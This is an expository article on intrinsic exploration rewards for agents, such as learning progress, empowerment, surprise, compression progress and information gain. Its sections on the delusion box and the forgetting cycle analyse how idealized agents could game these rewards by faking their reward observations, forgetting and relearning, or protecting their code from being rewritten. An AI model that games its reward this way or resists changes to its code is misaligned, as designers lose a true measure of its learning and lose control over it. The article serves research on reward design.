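In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its later actions, the opposite direction from empowerment. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. If we treat the environment as a second agent whose actions are the first agent's observations, the first agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In poker, the more Alice's moves affect Bob's, the more empowered Alice is and the more plastic Bob is.

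Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't maximize both empowerment and plasticity over the same period. With two possible actions and two possible observations, the sum of the two can't exceed about 1 bit per step. The limit still allows an agent to alternate between periods of listening and periods of control.

They illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the far-left room, the lever does nothing and a coin flip determines the light. In the far-right room, the lever controls the light completely, and the rooms in between mix the two. An agent rewarded for empowerment would go to the far-right room, where it can't detect a slow change in the coin's bias. A proof about an alarm similarly shows that empowerment can favor a responsive display over evidence.

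However, an agent can have plasticity without learning. An agent that presses the left button after every 0 from Box C and the right button after every 1 has about 1 bit of plasticity per step, yet it learns nothing about the coin. In a deterministic environment, plasticity is always zero under this definition, because the agent's actions determine its observations. The agent may still have much to learn there, such as Box B's digit. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory or internal state instead, which would come closer to measuring what it learns.

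## Can an agent earn reward by forgetting, by altering its inputs or by making its own puzzles?

A measure of how much an agent's memory changes would count forgetting as well as learning. Several of the rewards described so far have the same weakness, at least in theory. Designers can remove most of this weakness by subtracting reward whenever the agent loses knowledge. It is harder to stop an agent from feeding itself easy observations or setting itself puzzles, because it may then be making correct predictions and really learning.

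### A forgetting cycle

Suppose an agent is 99% sure, correctly, that Box B always returns 1. A memory fault lowers its confidence to 50%, and a later update restores it to 99%. The agent ends up knowing what it knew at the start, so a reward for knowledge should add up to zero over the cycle.

If the reward is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones, the agent earns 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.01) = 2.33 bits when its confidence falls from 99% to 50%, but only 0.92 bits when it recovers. Forgetting earns more because the divergence is large when the new beliefs give substantial probability to something the old ones had almost ruled out. If the reward is the drop in entropy, the agent loses 0.92 bits when it forgets and gets them back when it relearns.

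Learning progress works the same way if the program measures it as the drop in the agent's surprise at seeing a 1. That surprise is 0.01 bits when the agent is 99% sure it will see a 1, and 1 bit when it is 50% sure.

| Reward | Forgetting | Relearning | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of new beliefs from old | +2.33 bits | +0.92 bits | +3.25 bits |
| Drop in entropy | −0.92 bits | +0.92 bits | 0 bits |
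| Learning progress, sign kept | −0.99 bits | +0.99 bits | 0 bits |
| Learning progress, negative values set to zero | 0 bits | +0.99 bits | +0.99 bits |
| Absolute learning progress | +0.99 bits | +0.99 bits | +1.97 bits |

A designer might set negative values to zero so that a temporary setback doesn't discourage the agent. But this also removes the penalty for forgetting, so the agent can earn 0.99 bits from every cycle of forgetting and relearning. If the designer keeps the negative values, discounting makes the total reward for a cycle slightly negative, because the loss comes before the gain. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, the 2026 fruit fly study, keeps them in its learning-progress reward.

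An agent can earn reward by forgetting even when the reward equals a signed measure on average. One of the rewards that Viteri and colleagues analyze adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. When beliefs change only through evidence and Bayes' rule, its expected total equals the rise in the sum of the squared probabilities. In the forgetting cycle, that sum falls from 0.98 to 0.50 and returns to 0.98, for a net change of zero. But the agent earns 0.48 each way, because a squared change is never negative. The equality doesn't hold here because a memory fault changes the agent's beliefs without evidence.

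Keeping the sign does not always prevent reward for false certainty. If Box B returns 1 but the agent goes from even odds to being 99% sure that it returns 0, rewarding the drop in entropy would still give the agent 0.92 bits. Learning progress would give it −5.64 bits, because the program scores the forecast against the digit the box returns.

The sign also helps only if the program detects the forgetting. One-step improvement misses whatever a network forgets about one room while training in another. γ-progress can miss it too, because its slow copy trails the world model by only about 1,000 updates. If the model forgot a room 5,000 updates ago, the copy has forgotten it too. When the agent returns, the model relearns the room before the copy does, and the agent earns reward for the difference.

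### Why some designers reward falling competence

Some designers use absolute learning progress deliberately. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, describe a robot that sets its own goals, such as points for its hand to reach. The program divides the possible goals into regions and scores each attempt by the negative squared distance between the goal and where the robot ended up, or as 0 if it came close enough. A region's interest is

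interest = |(sum of scores in the older half) − (sum of scores in the newer half)| / ζ,

where ζ is the number of recent attempts that the program considers. If the average score falls from −5 to −1 in size, the interest is 2, and it is also 2 if the average worsens from −1 to −5.

Baranes and Oudeyer give a practical reason for this. If part of the robot's body breaks or its surroundings change, it may lose a skill it had mastered. The robot should then go back to that region, at least to find out whether it can recover the skill. If the program kept the sign, the region would look worse than one where nothing was changing.

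Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, use the same idea with a simulated robot arm that learns to reach, push, lift and stack. In a tenth of its episodes, the agent tests itself on a random type of task. Its learning progress on that type, LP, is the change in its success rate between one window of tests and the next. The agent chooses what to practice with probability

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε)·|LP_i| / Σ|LP_j|,

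where N is the number of task types and ε is the share of choices made at random. For example, suppose the success rate rose by 0.3 on one type, fell by 0.2 on another and stayed the same on the rest. Apart from the random choices, the agent would spend 60% of its practice on the first and 40% on the second.

In one run, the agent's success at lifting dropped after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because training on other tasks had overwritten part of the skill. The formula then led it to practice lifting again. Colas and colleagues could not produce such forgetting on demand, so they simulated a faulty sensor that shifted the perceived position of one cube. Agents that used the formula recovered 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose tasks at random. The formula also helped more as the experimenters added impossible tasks, such as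 pushing cubes that were out of reach.

These results show that the formula beats random choice, but they don't isolate the benefit of the absolute value. That would require comparing the formula with a version that ignores falling success rates. An agent using that version would still occasionally practice the damaged skill through random choices, and would practice it more often once its success rate began to rise.

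Impossible tasks are also distractions that are easy to ignore, because their success rate stays near zero. A task that succeeds at random half the time would be harder to ignore, because the absolute value counts chance changes in the success rate as progress, whether they rise or fall.

Colas and colleagues' agent has little opportunity to exploit the forgetting cycle. Its policy earns reward for achieving goals, and absolute learning progress only determines which goals it practices. No part of the program plans ahead to raise future learning progress. If a designer instead rewarded a planner for absolute learning progress, the planner could earn reward by letting a skill decay and then restoring it.

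### The delusion box

An agent can also raise its reward by changing what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study this with a thought experiment in which each observation from the environment passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. At every step, the agent can give the box a program that replaces the observation with anything the agent chooses. They consider four idealized agents based on AIXI.

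The first agent maximizes a reward that arrives as part of the observation. It can program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 if r̄ is 0.5.

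The second agent tries to reach a goal and judges from its observations whether it has. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so if reaching the goal would take ten steps and faking the evidence takes one, the agent will use the box as soon as P exceeds 1/512.

The third agent earns a point for every correct prediction. It can set the box to show the same picture forever, which makes prediction easy but cuts the agent off from the world. The first agent fares better because it can replace the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact.

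The fourth is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to make its history of observations as improbable as possible under its initial beliefs. In a world without randomness, each improbable observation rules out many hypotheses. Once the agent knows that the box exists, the output of a program it wrote rules out almost nothing more. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will not use the box consistently, because it can learn more from the environment. They argue this for a version of the agent that already knows how the environment works, and they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn this.

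The argument fails if the box can generate random observations. A frame of 200 random black or white pixels would make the history 2^200 times less probable, which is hard for any real observation to match. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) therefore limits the conclusion to boxes that cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. The fourth agent, the only one of the four that resists the delusion box, could still spend its life watching noise, because its formula is a whole-history version of the Square reward, which Orseau and colleagues later found to attract agents to noise.

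Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code. The box already gives the first agent the maximum reward, so the agent can gain only by lasting longer, and it behaves as if its only aim were to survive. The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to notice threats, but looking leads to wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, though it still has to explore to gain knowledge. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best suited of the four to general intelligence, but the problem with noise weakens that conclusion considerably.

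Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that their arguments are not complete proofs. As a remedy, he proposes that the agent infer a model of the environment and then score the state of the world according to that model, instead of scoring its observations. He gives the example of his own dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they really are. A film of happy dogs would not change his belief about them, so it would not satisfy his goal.

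Hibbard supports the remedy with two worked examples, not a general proof. The remedy also depends on an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, which is a more immediate problem than self-delusion. The remedy is also designed for goals about the world. Rewards for prediction or learning are about the agent's model, so it is less clear what scoring the state of the world would mean for them.

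### Rewarding low surprise

The prediction-seeking agent shows a more general problem with rewarding low surprise. If each bit of surprise reduces the agent's reward by 1 bit, it does best by pressing Box A forever, so it never learns Box B's digit.

Under the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to keep their surprise low. Critics ask why they don't all find a dark, quiet room and stay there, an objection biologists and philosophers call the dark-room problem. Friston's defenders reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misapprehension, because most creatures have built-in expectations, such as not going hungry, and would find life in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might feel at home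 in a dark room.

This reply works only if the expectations stay fixed regardless of experience. Suppose a creature expects to eat on nine days out of ten. A day without food then carries 3.32 bits of surprise, so the creature has a strong incentive to leave the room. But if it updates that expectation as though it were based on ten earlier days, then after 90 days without food it assigns a 91% chance to another, which would carry only 0.14 bits of surprise. The fixed expectation acts as a goal, and the designer of an artificial agent would have to supply it.

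*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards low surprise without such built-in goals. Its agent keeps a simple statistical model of the states it has seen during the current episode. At each step it earns the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the new state, and then updates the model. The policy receives the model's current parameters as input, so it can learn to accept surprises now to make the future more predictable. In the paper's example, a robot builds a shelter whose inside is unfamiliar at first but soon becomes more predictable than the weather.

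The surprise-minimizing agent learned useful behavior in worlds that become disorderly on their own. In Tetris, where pieces pile up unless the player clears them, it learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, doing about as well as an agent trained to avoid losing. Agents given ICM or RND, the two bonuses for prediction error, built ever more varied piles and scored worse over time. In VizDoom, the surprise-minimizing agent dodged fireballs. As a simulated humanoid, it learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking versions jumped off.

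To identify suitable worlds, Berseth and colleagues compared the variety of states that different agents visited. The table shows the estimated entropy of the states each agent visited, minus the entropy for an agent that acts at random.

| Game | Agent rewarded by RND | Agent rewarded for low surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (VizDoom) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 |
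| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 |
| River Raid (Atari) | −5.5 | 5.8 |

In the first two games, random actions lead to about as much variety as RND does, so an agent needs skill to keep things orderly. In Berzerk, low surprise is easy to achieve, and an agent needs skill to find variety. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their method may settle on trivial behavior in such static worlds, and they expect it to do poorly on most Atari games. River Raid fits neither pattern, since each agent did the opposite of what its reward encouraged.

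Rewarding low surprise also does little to help an agent find a less surprising place. In one task, monsters chase the agent through a house, and a safe room lies behind doors whose positions change every episode. The agent did not explore enough to reach the room until the experimenters added a bonus for rarely visited states. With the bonus, it searched for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

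A reward for low surprise discourages an agent from forgetting what it is looking at, but can encourage it to forget everything else. Suppose an agent has spent half of an episode in each of two rooms, and its model gives each room a probability of 1/2. Staying in the first room produces about 1 bit of surprise per step at first. If the agent forgot the second room, its model would give the first a probability of 1 and the surprise would disappear. The agent would know less about the house but would predict its own future better, as long as it stayed in the first room.

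### Encrypted zeros

Compression progress does not reward an agent for staying in a dark room. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, and suggested that it would lead to science and art. In the discussion afterwards, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular data with random keys and later reveal the keys.

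Suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the whole record with the key and a short program. It saves about a million bits and earns that much reward, although it has learned only that the device was hiding zeros. The device can then repeat this with a new key. The agent is neither deluded nor forgetful, and each key is a true fact that it did not know before.

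Shuffling a pack of cards would not earn an agent any reward for compression progress, because the order of the cards never becomes compressible. But an agent rewarded for information gain could earn about 226 bits from every shuffle if it treated the order of the 52 cards as a fact to discover.

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes a similar puzzle suggested by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a longer sequence that looks random. Suppose it expands a seed of n bits into 2n bits. An agent that can't work out the seed has to store all 2n bits. After reading the seed, it can store the seed and the generator's short program instead, which saves about n bits. The agent can make this saving as large as it likes by using a longer seed.

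Looks shows that the saving depends on how the agent counts computing time. Let n be 1,000. If only program length matters, the agent can store roughly the first 1,000 bits of the sequence, along with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them and then generates the rest. This already takes only about 1,000 bits, so reading the seed saves nothing. But the program might have to try 2^1000 seeds, which no real computer could do.

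Schmidhuber offers another way to measure a compressed record, which charges for time:

C = (length in bits) + log₂(running time).

Halving the running time is then worth as much as saving 1 bit. Looks estimates that with this kind of charge, reading the seed saves at most about log₂ n bits, or 10 bits in this example. However, that estimate appears to count the search time but not the 1,000 stored bits that the search needs. When both are counted, the record's total is about 1,000 + log₂(1,000 × 2^1000), or 2,010 bits, before the agent reads the seed, and about 1,010 bits afterwards, including a small charge for running the generator. The saving is about 1,000 bits again, so charging for time in this way would restore nearly all of the reward.

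In either case, the objection applies to agents with limited computing power, for which Schmidhuber intended the reward. Looks suggests weighting data by kind, with no weight for pseudorandom sequences and more for books or human faces. This would remove the incentive, but designers would have to decide in advance which data matter, and Looks concedes that the approach is less elegant.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate learnable structure from apparent randomness, which compression progress mixes together. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a limit on computing time. The program's length measures the structure an observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. The number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known measures how much looks random. They prove that the output of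 a secure pseudorandom generator looks almost entirely random to any observer with a realistic time limit, and contains almost no learnable structure.

A reward for learnable structure might therefore exclude Rayhawk's puzzle, though Finzi and colleagues do not propose such a reward. It would need a careful definition, because their proof covers sequences from a randomly chosen seed, while an agent has only a single record. If the agent wrote the seed into its program, the program would become 1,000 bits longer, and the reward could wrongly count those bits as structure.

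### Scoring both compressors on the same record

Schmidhuber's safeguard is to test the old and new compressors on the same stored history, so the agent can't earn reward just by moving to an easier view. The agent also loses reward for forgetting. If training in one room makes the compressor worse at describing another, the stored record of the other room takes more bits. This penalty requires a signed reward, so that worse compression subtracts from it, as in the version Schmidhuber calls most obvious.

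The rule does not stop an agent from earning reward by making its own puzzles, because the new compressor really does encode the history in fewer bits. With Rayhawk's puzzle, the rule can even increase the reward. By the time the agent has read the seed, its history contains the 2,000 pseudorandom bits and the 1,000 bits of the seed. If the old compressor can't search for the seed, it needs 3,000 bits for this history. The new compressor needs about 1,000, so the agent earns about 2,000 bits of reward.

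It also lets an agent gain reward by forgetting, because the record keeps growing. Suppose an agent has pressed Box B 100 times and its compressor has learned the digit, so the results take up almost no space. If the compressor forgets the digit, the same results need 100 bits and the agent loses 100 bits of reward. The agent then presses the box another 100 times before its compressor relearns the digit. Relearning it shrinks the record from 200 bits to almost nothing and earns 200 bits of reward, for a net gain of 100.

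Discounting can turn such a cycle into a net loss. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the 200 bits are worth only 73 at the time of the loss, so the agent ends up 27 bits behind. But if the compressor forgot after only 10 presses, the agent would lose 10 bits and later earn 110, worth 40 at the time of the loss, for a net gain of 30 bits.

These cases are calculations rather than experiments, and they follow from how the rewards add up. Apart from the compressor's starting length, the undiscounted total reward is the number of bits the observations needed as they arrived, minus the number the whole record needs at the end. Forgetting increases the number of bits new observations need on arrival. The total is largest for data that look random at first and later turn out to be simple, which can be true of both encrypted zeros and falling apples.

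## Does the best-paid policy learn the most?

A reward can ignore noise and still lead an agent to pass up something it could have learned. To look for such cases, Viteri and colleagues (October 2026) set training aside and worked out which policy would earn the most under each reward formula and what an agent following that policy would learn. In one small environment, the highest-reward policies for visit counts, surprise and empowerment all skip an observation that the agent can never make up for later. Information gain does better, but which policy earns the most depends on how the program adds up the rewards.

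### When one record can stand in for another

A policy produces a history, the record of the agent's actions and observations. Under Viteri and colleagues' criterion, one policy explores at least as well as another if its history can substitute for the other's.

Suppose one agent presses Box B, which always returns the same unknown digit, and another presses only Box C, which tosses a fair coin. The first agent can generate digits with the same odds as Box C's by tossing a coin, but the second can't use its history to reproduce the first's, because Box C's digits have the same odds whatever Box B holds and so provide no information about what pressing B would have shown.

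A decoder is a rule, possibly a random one, that turns one history into an imitation of another. It does not know which of the possible worlds the history came from, yet its imitations must have the right probabilities in every one of them. The error is what remains with the best decoder in its worst world:

error = min over decoders, max over worlds, of ½·Σ|p(z) − p̂(z)|.

Here p(z) is the true probability of history z under the policy to be imitated, and p̂(z) is its probability in the imitation. An error of 0 means a perfect imitation. If Box B returns 1, a press gives 1 with probability 1, but an imitation that guesses 0 or 1 with equal probability gives 1 only half the time. Its error is ½·(|1 − ½| + |0 − ½|) = ½.

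One policy strictly dominates another if, given enough time, it can imitate any finite stretch of the other's history to any desired accuracy, but the other can't do the same in return.

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam developed this way of comparing experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. The error also limits how much expected payoff someone can lose by relying on an imitation instead of the real record. For a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 lowers the best expected payoff by at most 0.1.

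An agent can't do better on this criterion by watching known noise, because a decoder can supply that noise. For example, watching a pack of cards being shuffled doesn't help if the shuffle is equally random in every world. Forgetting doesn't help either, because the comparison uses the complete history, not just what the agent remembers.

### The alarm machine

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. There is one possible world for each delay and one more in which the alarm stays silent. The agent's first button press selects one of two permanent modes:

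- Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display stays off.
- Play keeps the display on. Two play buttons control which digit appears, and the machine picks its color at random. The agent already knows this rule, which is the same in every world.

In both modes, every second step shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment.

An agent that inspects loses no evidence by giving up the display, because a decoder can copy the agent's alarm observations and generate the digits and colors from the known rule. An agent that plays can't recover the answer it skipped. If the alarm has been silent for a million steps, the history is equally likely in a world where the alarm never rings and in one where it rings later, but inspection would have given opposite answers in the two. Any decoder must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, so the error is 1/2. If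 a policy inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2.

This is a worst-case figure, and the worst world changes over time. An alarm set for any particular time eventually rings, but there are always worlds with later alarms. For rewards that depend on beliefs, the agent starts with a 1/2 probability that the alarm never rings, and each successive delay is half as probable as the one before. After ten silent observations, a playing agent would see only a 1 in 1,025 chance that the alarm will still ring, but its error under the criterion would still be 1/2.

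### Which rewards favor inspection?

The best-paid policy depends on both the reward and how the program adds it up.

| Reward | How rewards add up | Best-paid first choice | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Total over 64 or more steps | Play | 1/2 |
| Shannon surprise | Discounted total | Play | 1/2 |
| Square surprise | Discounted total | Play | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Discounted total or long-run average | Play | 1/2 |
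| Information gain | Discounted total | Inspection | 0 |
| Information gain | Undiscounted total | All policies tie | 0 to 1/2 |

The visit-count reward is 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that the agent has made N times before. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same blank, so the reward soon becomes small. Play produces more varied observations, so its reward shrinks more slowly. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that inspects earns at most about 64, while one that keeps pressing the same play button earns about 104. If the agent runs forever, every policy has an infinite total and an average per step that falls to zero, so neither measure can rank the policies.

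Two of the knowledge-seeking agents from the gridworld use Shannon and Square surprise as their rewards. The first observation carries 2 bits of Shannon surprise whether the agent inspects or plays, although only inspection reveals anything about the alarm. After that, an agent that plays gets another bit from the random color at every display step. With γ = 0.99, playing yields about 54 bits in total and inspecting about 3. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any discount factor below 1, every reward-maximizing policy skips inspection.

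Empowerment favors play because the agent can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of control over each display observation. The calculation uses what the buttons actually do, so false beliefs do not affect the result. It counts only the last observation after a sequence of actions, and the proof does not cover versions that count earlier ones. Whether play is a mistake here also depends on the designer's purpose. A decoder can imitate the display's output but cannot restore the agent's control over the display.

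Three other rewards fall short in similarly small environments, where one possible first action reveals an unknown bit:

- The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions and unpredictable next states. The agent can read the bit or move at random to one of two states. The reward is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time. Its error is 1/3.
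- State-visitation entropy rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over states. A test sends the agent to a state that depends on the bit, while a random move sends it to either of two states with even odds. The best-paid policy never takes the test, so its error is 1/2.
- "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN) rewards skills that an observer can tell apart from the states they reach. With two skills, only one can ever read the bit, because otherwise both would sometimes end in the same state. The agent therefore reads the bit at most half the time, and its error is at least 1/4.

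### Why discounting matters for information gain

At the alarm machine, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty: one about whether the alarm will ring and, on average, one about when. Every policy eventually earns both bits on average, because a long silence makes even an agent that keeps playing nearly certain that the alarm will never ring. The undiscounted total therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer inspection.

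With discounting, inspection earns slightly more than play because it delivers the first bit immediately. At γ = 0.99, inspection earns 1.96 bits and play earns 1.91. A perfect maximizer would choose inspection however small the difference, but a learner with noisy estimates could easily miss it. With surprise as the reward, play earns about 51 bits more than inspection, a difference roughly a thousand times as large.

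The squared change in the agent's probabilities gives the same pattern. Its discounted total favors inspection, and its undiscounted total is 2/3 for every policy.

Compression progress poses a different difficulty, which Viteri and colleagues illustrate with a machine that has two buttons. Pressing one button first reveals an unknown bit, while pressing the other first makes the machine toss a coin. Either way, the machine repeats the resulting digit forever, so both records look like a random digit followed by copies of itself. If the compressor has no information about which button is which, swapping the buttons doesn't change any policy's expected reward. A policy that earns the most with one arrangement therefore also earns the most with the other, and in one of the two it first presses the coin-toss button, which reveals nothing about the unknown bit.

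The proof holds even if the compressor has unlimited computing power. It shows that some highest-reward policy can miss the bit, not that all of them do. It doesn't apply if the designer tells the compressor which button reveals the bit. This makes the comparison with information gain uneven, because an agent that computes information gain about the bit already has a model of what each button could reveal.

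### Four bits at once or three in stages

In another example, the unknown is a string of four fair bits, so there are 16 equally likely worlds. The agent can reveal all four bits with its first action, or it can start a sequence that reveals three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The table gives the undiscounted total for each choice.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
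|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in the square roots of probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The last two rewards favor the choice that reveals less. With the absolute-change reward, each world starts with a probability of 1/16. Learning one bit reduces eight of those probabilities to zero and doubles the other eight, for a total change of 1. Each later bit also gives a total change of 1. If the agent learns everything at once, the true world's probability rises by 15/16 and the others fall by a combined 15/16, for a total change of about 1.88. No single update can give more than 2, so an agent can earn more reward by learning in small steps.

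As in the forgetting cycle, the agent can earn more by taking a longer route through its beliefs, but here it forgets nothing and every update follows Bayes' rule. Information gain and the squared change avoid this problem because their expected totals depend only on the first and last beliefs.

The two rewards that lead an agent to choose the stages both come from the 2013 paper in which Orseau and colleagues introduced KL-KSA. They have this effect at every discount factor of 0.9 or higher, and also without discounting. Yet on the alarm machine, both lead the agent to choose inspection, even without discounting, where the options tie under information gain. A designer who tested the rewards only on the alarm machine would have rated these two above information gain.

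The proof that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take covers only actions still open to it. After an agent has chosen the three stages, no action can reveal the fourth bit, so the agent can predict every remaining possibility perfectly, but it still can't say what the other first action would have shown. Viteri and colleagues' criterion starts from the beginning, so it includes opportunities the agent has already lost.

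### When there are finitely many worlds

Information gain has a stronger guarantee if the agent considers only finitely many worlds and starts by giving each some probability. Suppose a designer scores beliefs with a strictly convex function, so the score rises on average whenever evidence changes the beliefs. Negative entropy and the sum of the squared probabilities are two such scores. The agent's total reward is the expected rise in the score over its whole life. Viteri and colleagues prove that if one policy strictly dominates another, its total reward is strictly higher. If some policy can explore completely, the policies with the highest total reward are exactly the ones that explore completely.

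The finite number of worlds matters because the reward depends on the average error across worlds, while the criterion depends on the error in the worst one. If the least likely world has probability a and the average error is ε, the error in any world is at most ε/a. With 100 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in each. On the alarm machine, later alarms have ever smaller probabilities, so no such limit exists.

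The theorem covers undiscounted totals. With discounting, the policy with the highest return may not learn the most. Suppose an agent must make an irreversible choice between learning one bit now and learning two bits, including that one, after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the two bits are worth only 0.73 at the start, so the agent takes the single bit and learns less, even though discounting helps information gain on the alarm machine.

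Nedergaard and Morales (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, argue that an intrinsic reward should depend on the agent's information about the environment and not on how the agent represents it. They study how far requirements like this one narrow the choice of formula. Latent Bayesian surprise does not always meet this requirement, because the reward it gives for noise can depend on the scale of the observations.

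### A score for every improvement

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement, whatever the set of worlds:

score = 1 − Σ w_j·ℓ_j.

Each j stands for a finite plan that the agent could have followed from the start. The error ℓ_j is what remains when we use the agent's history to imitate that plan's history, however long the agent collects evidence. The weights w_j are positive and add up to 1. The list of plans is infinite, but a designer can order it so that it comes as close as needed to every possible plan. A policy that explores completely scores 1, so only inspection scores 1 on the alarm machine.

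Sometimes no policy can learn everything. Suppose the first action reads one of two unknown bits and makes the other inaccessible. A policy that reads the first bit with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. Reducing one error increases the other, so no policy dominates any other. The score depends on how much weight the designer gives to each bit.

There is also no general algorithm for computing the score. The proof uses two worlds that differ in a single bit, which the agent can reveal at any time. Consider a policy that runs a program a little further at each step and reveals the bit only when the program halts. If the program halts, the agent learns the bit and the policy gets a full score. If the program never halts, the bit stays hidden and the policy gets a lower score. An algorithm that could compute the score of any such policy to any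 accuracy could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The same obstacle applies to any score that never falls when exploration improves and is higher for revealing the bit at once than for waiting forever. Designers may still be able to compute scores in restricted settings, such as when the number of steps is fixed.

### Testing short versions by planning

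Viteri and colleagues tested such a setting with 22 sets of worlds. Each set contained four or eight possible worlds, with two actions and two observations. They built seven sets by hand, with noisy sensors and sometimes delays or irreversible choices, and generated the rules of the other fifteen at random. The planning program was given the rules of every world, but not which one the agent was in.

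Each method planned three steps of exploration. A plan without random choices needs one first action, one action for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible pairs of observations. Those seven choices between two actions give 128 plans. One new objective minimized the average error in imitating these plans, and another minimized the largest error. The researchers then measured each method's error on whichever of the 32,768 four-step plans was hardest to imitate.

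On that test, the average-error objective beat the squared-change reward in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two. For each average-error policy, the researchers then looked for a second policy that minimized the largest error on the three-step plans while earning at least as much squared-change reward. This second policy beat the average-error policy in 15 sets, lost in six and tied in one. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy's history could exactly imitate the other's, so the wins reflect different trade-offs rather than clearly better exploration.

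The researchers also used one three-step policy from each of six methods as a reference, then let every method plan again with more steps. For each method, the table shows the number of sets, out of 22, in which its new history could be used to imitate all six references with an error of at most 0.02.

| Method | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |
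| Smallest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Squared change in probabilities | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Visit counts | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The two new objectives led after five steps but not after four. With a stricter limit of 0.01, their lead after five steps nearly disappeared. Their counts were ten and nine sets, compared with nine for the squared change.

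A longer plan sometimes missed what a shorter one would have found, even though it collected more evidence. In one set with a delayed sensor, the four-step squared-change policy imitated the same method's three-step policy with an error of 0.07. The longer plan had gathered different evidence. A policy that kept this error within 0.02 would have received only about 0.5% less reward, so a very small difference in reward led to the loss.

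An earlier benchmark used ten sets of four worlds and measured how accurately yes-or-no questions about which world an agent was in could be answered from its history. A new objective based on imitation error tied with the squared change on five sets and lost to it on the other five, and it failed the standard that Viteri and colleagues had set in advance. They do not claim that the new objectives would do better outside the 22-set study. Its favorable results are weak evidence for that, because they chose its comparisons after looking at its cases.

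### From perfect maximizers to trained agents

If a result about perfect maximizers shows that the highest-reward policy skips inspection, better training on the same reward won't fix the problem, because it will bring an agent closer to skipping inspection. An agent that still inspected would do so because of imperfect training, a second reward or some other influence.

The reverse inference is weaker, because a trained agent may never find the policy that earns the most reward. The gridworld agents planned only six steps ahead and sampled 600 possible futures for each decision, although their discount factor of 0.99 gave weight to much later rewards. Aslanides and colleagues describe the agents as short-sighted, with suboptimal and highly random behavior. Such an agent's behavior may depend as much on the planner as on the reward.

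Training can also supply evidence the final policy would not collect. If an agent practices on the same alarm machine many times, it may inspect in an early attempt, learn the answer, and later settle on play. Viteri and colleagues' criterion would give the final policy an error of 1/2, even though the training evidence includes the answer. The results apply most directly to choices that an agent can make only once.

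*Minding Motivation* (2025) describes the effects of intrinsic rewards on trained agents' behavior as largely unknown, because leading experimental designs measure only how much task reward the agents collect over time. Only a handful of studies examine the behavior itself. Many experiments also use tasks that agents can't learn without a bonus, so there is no ordinary behavior to compare against.

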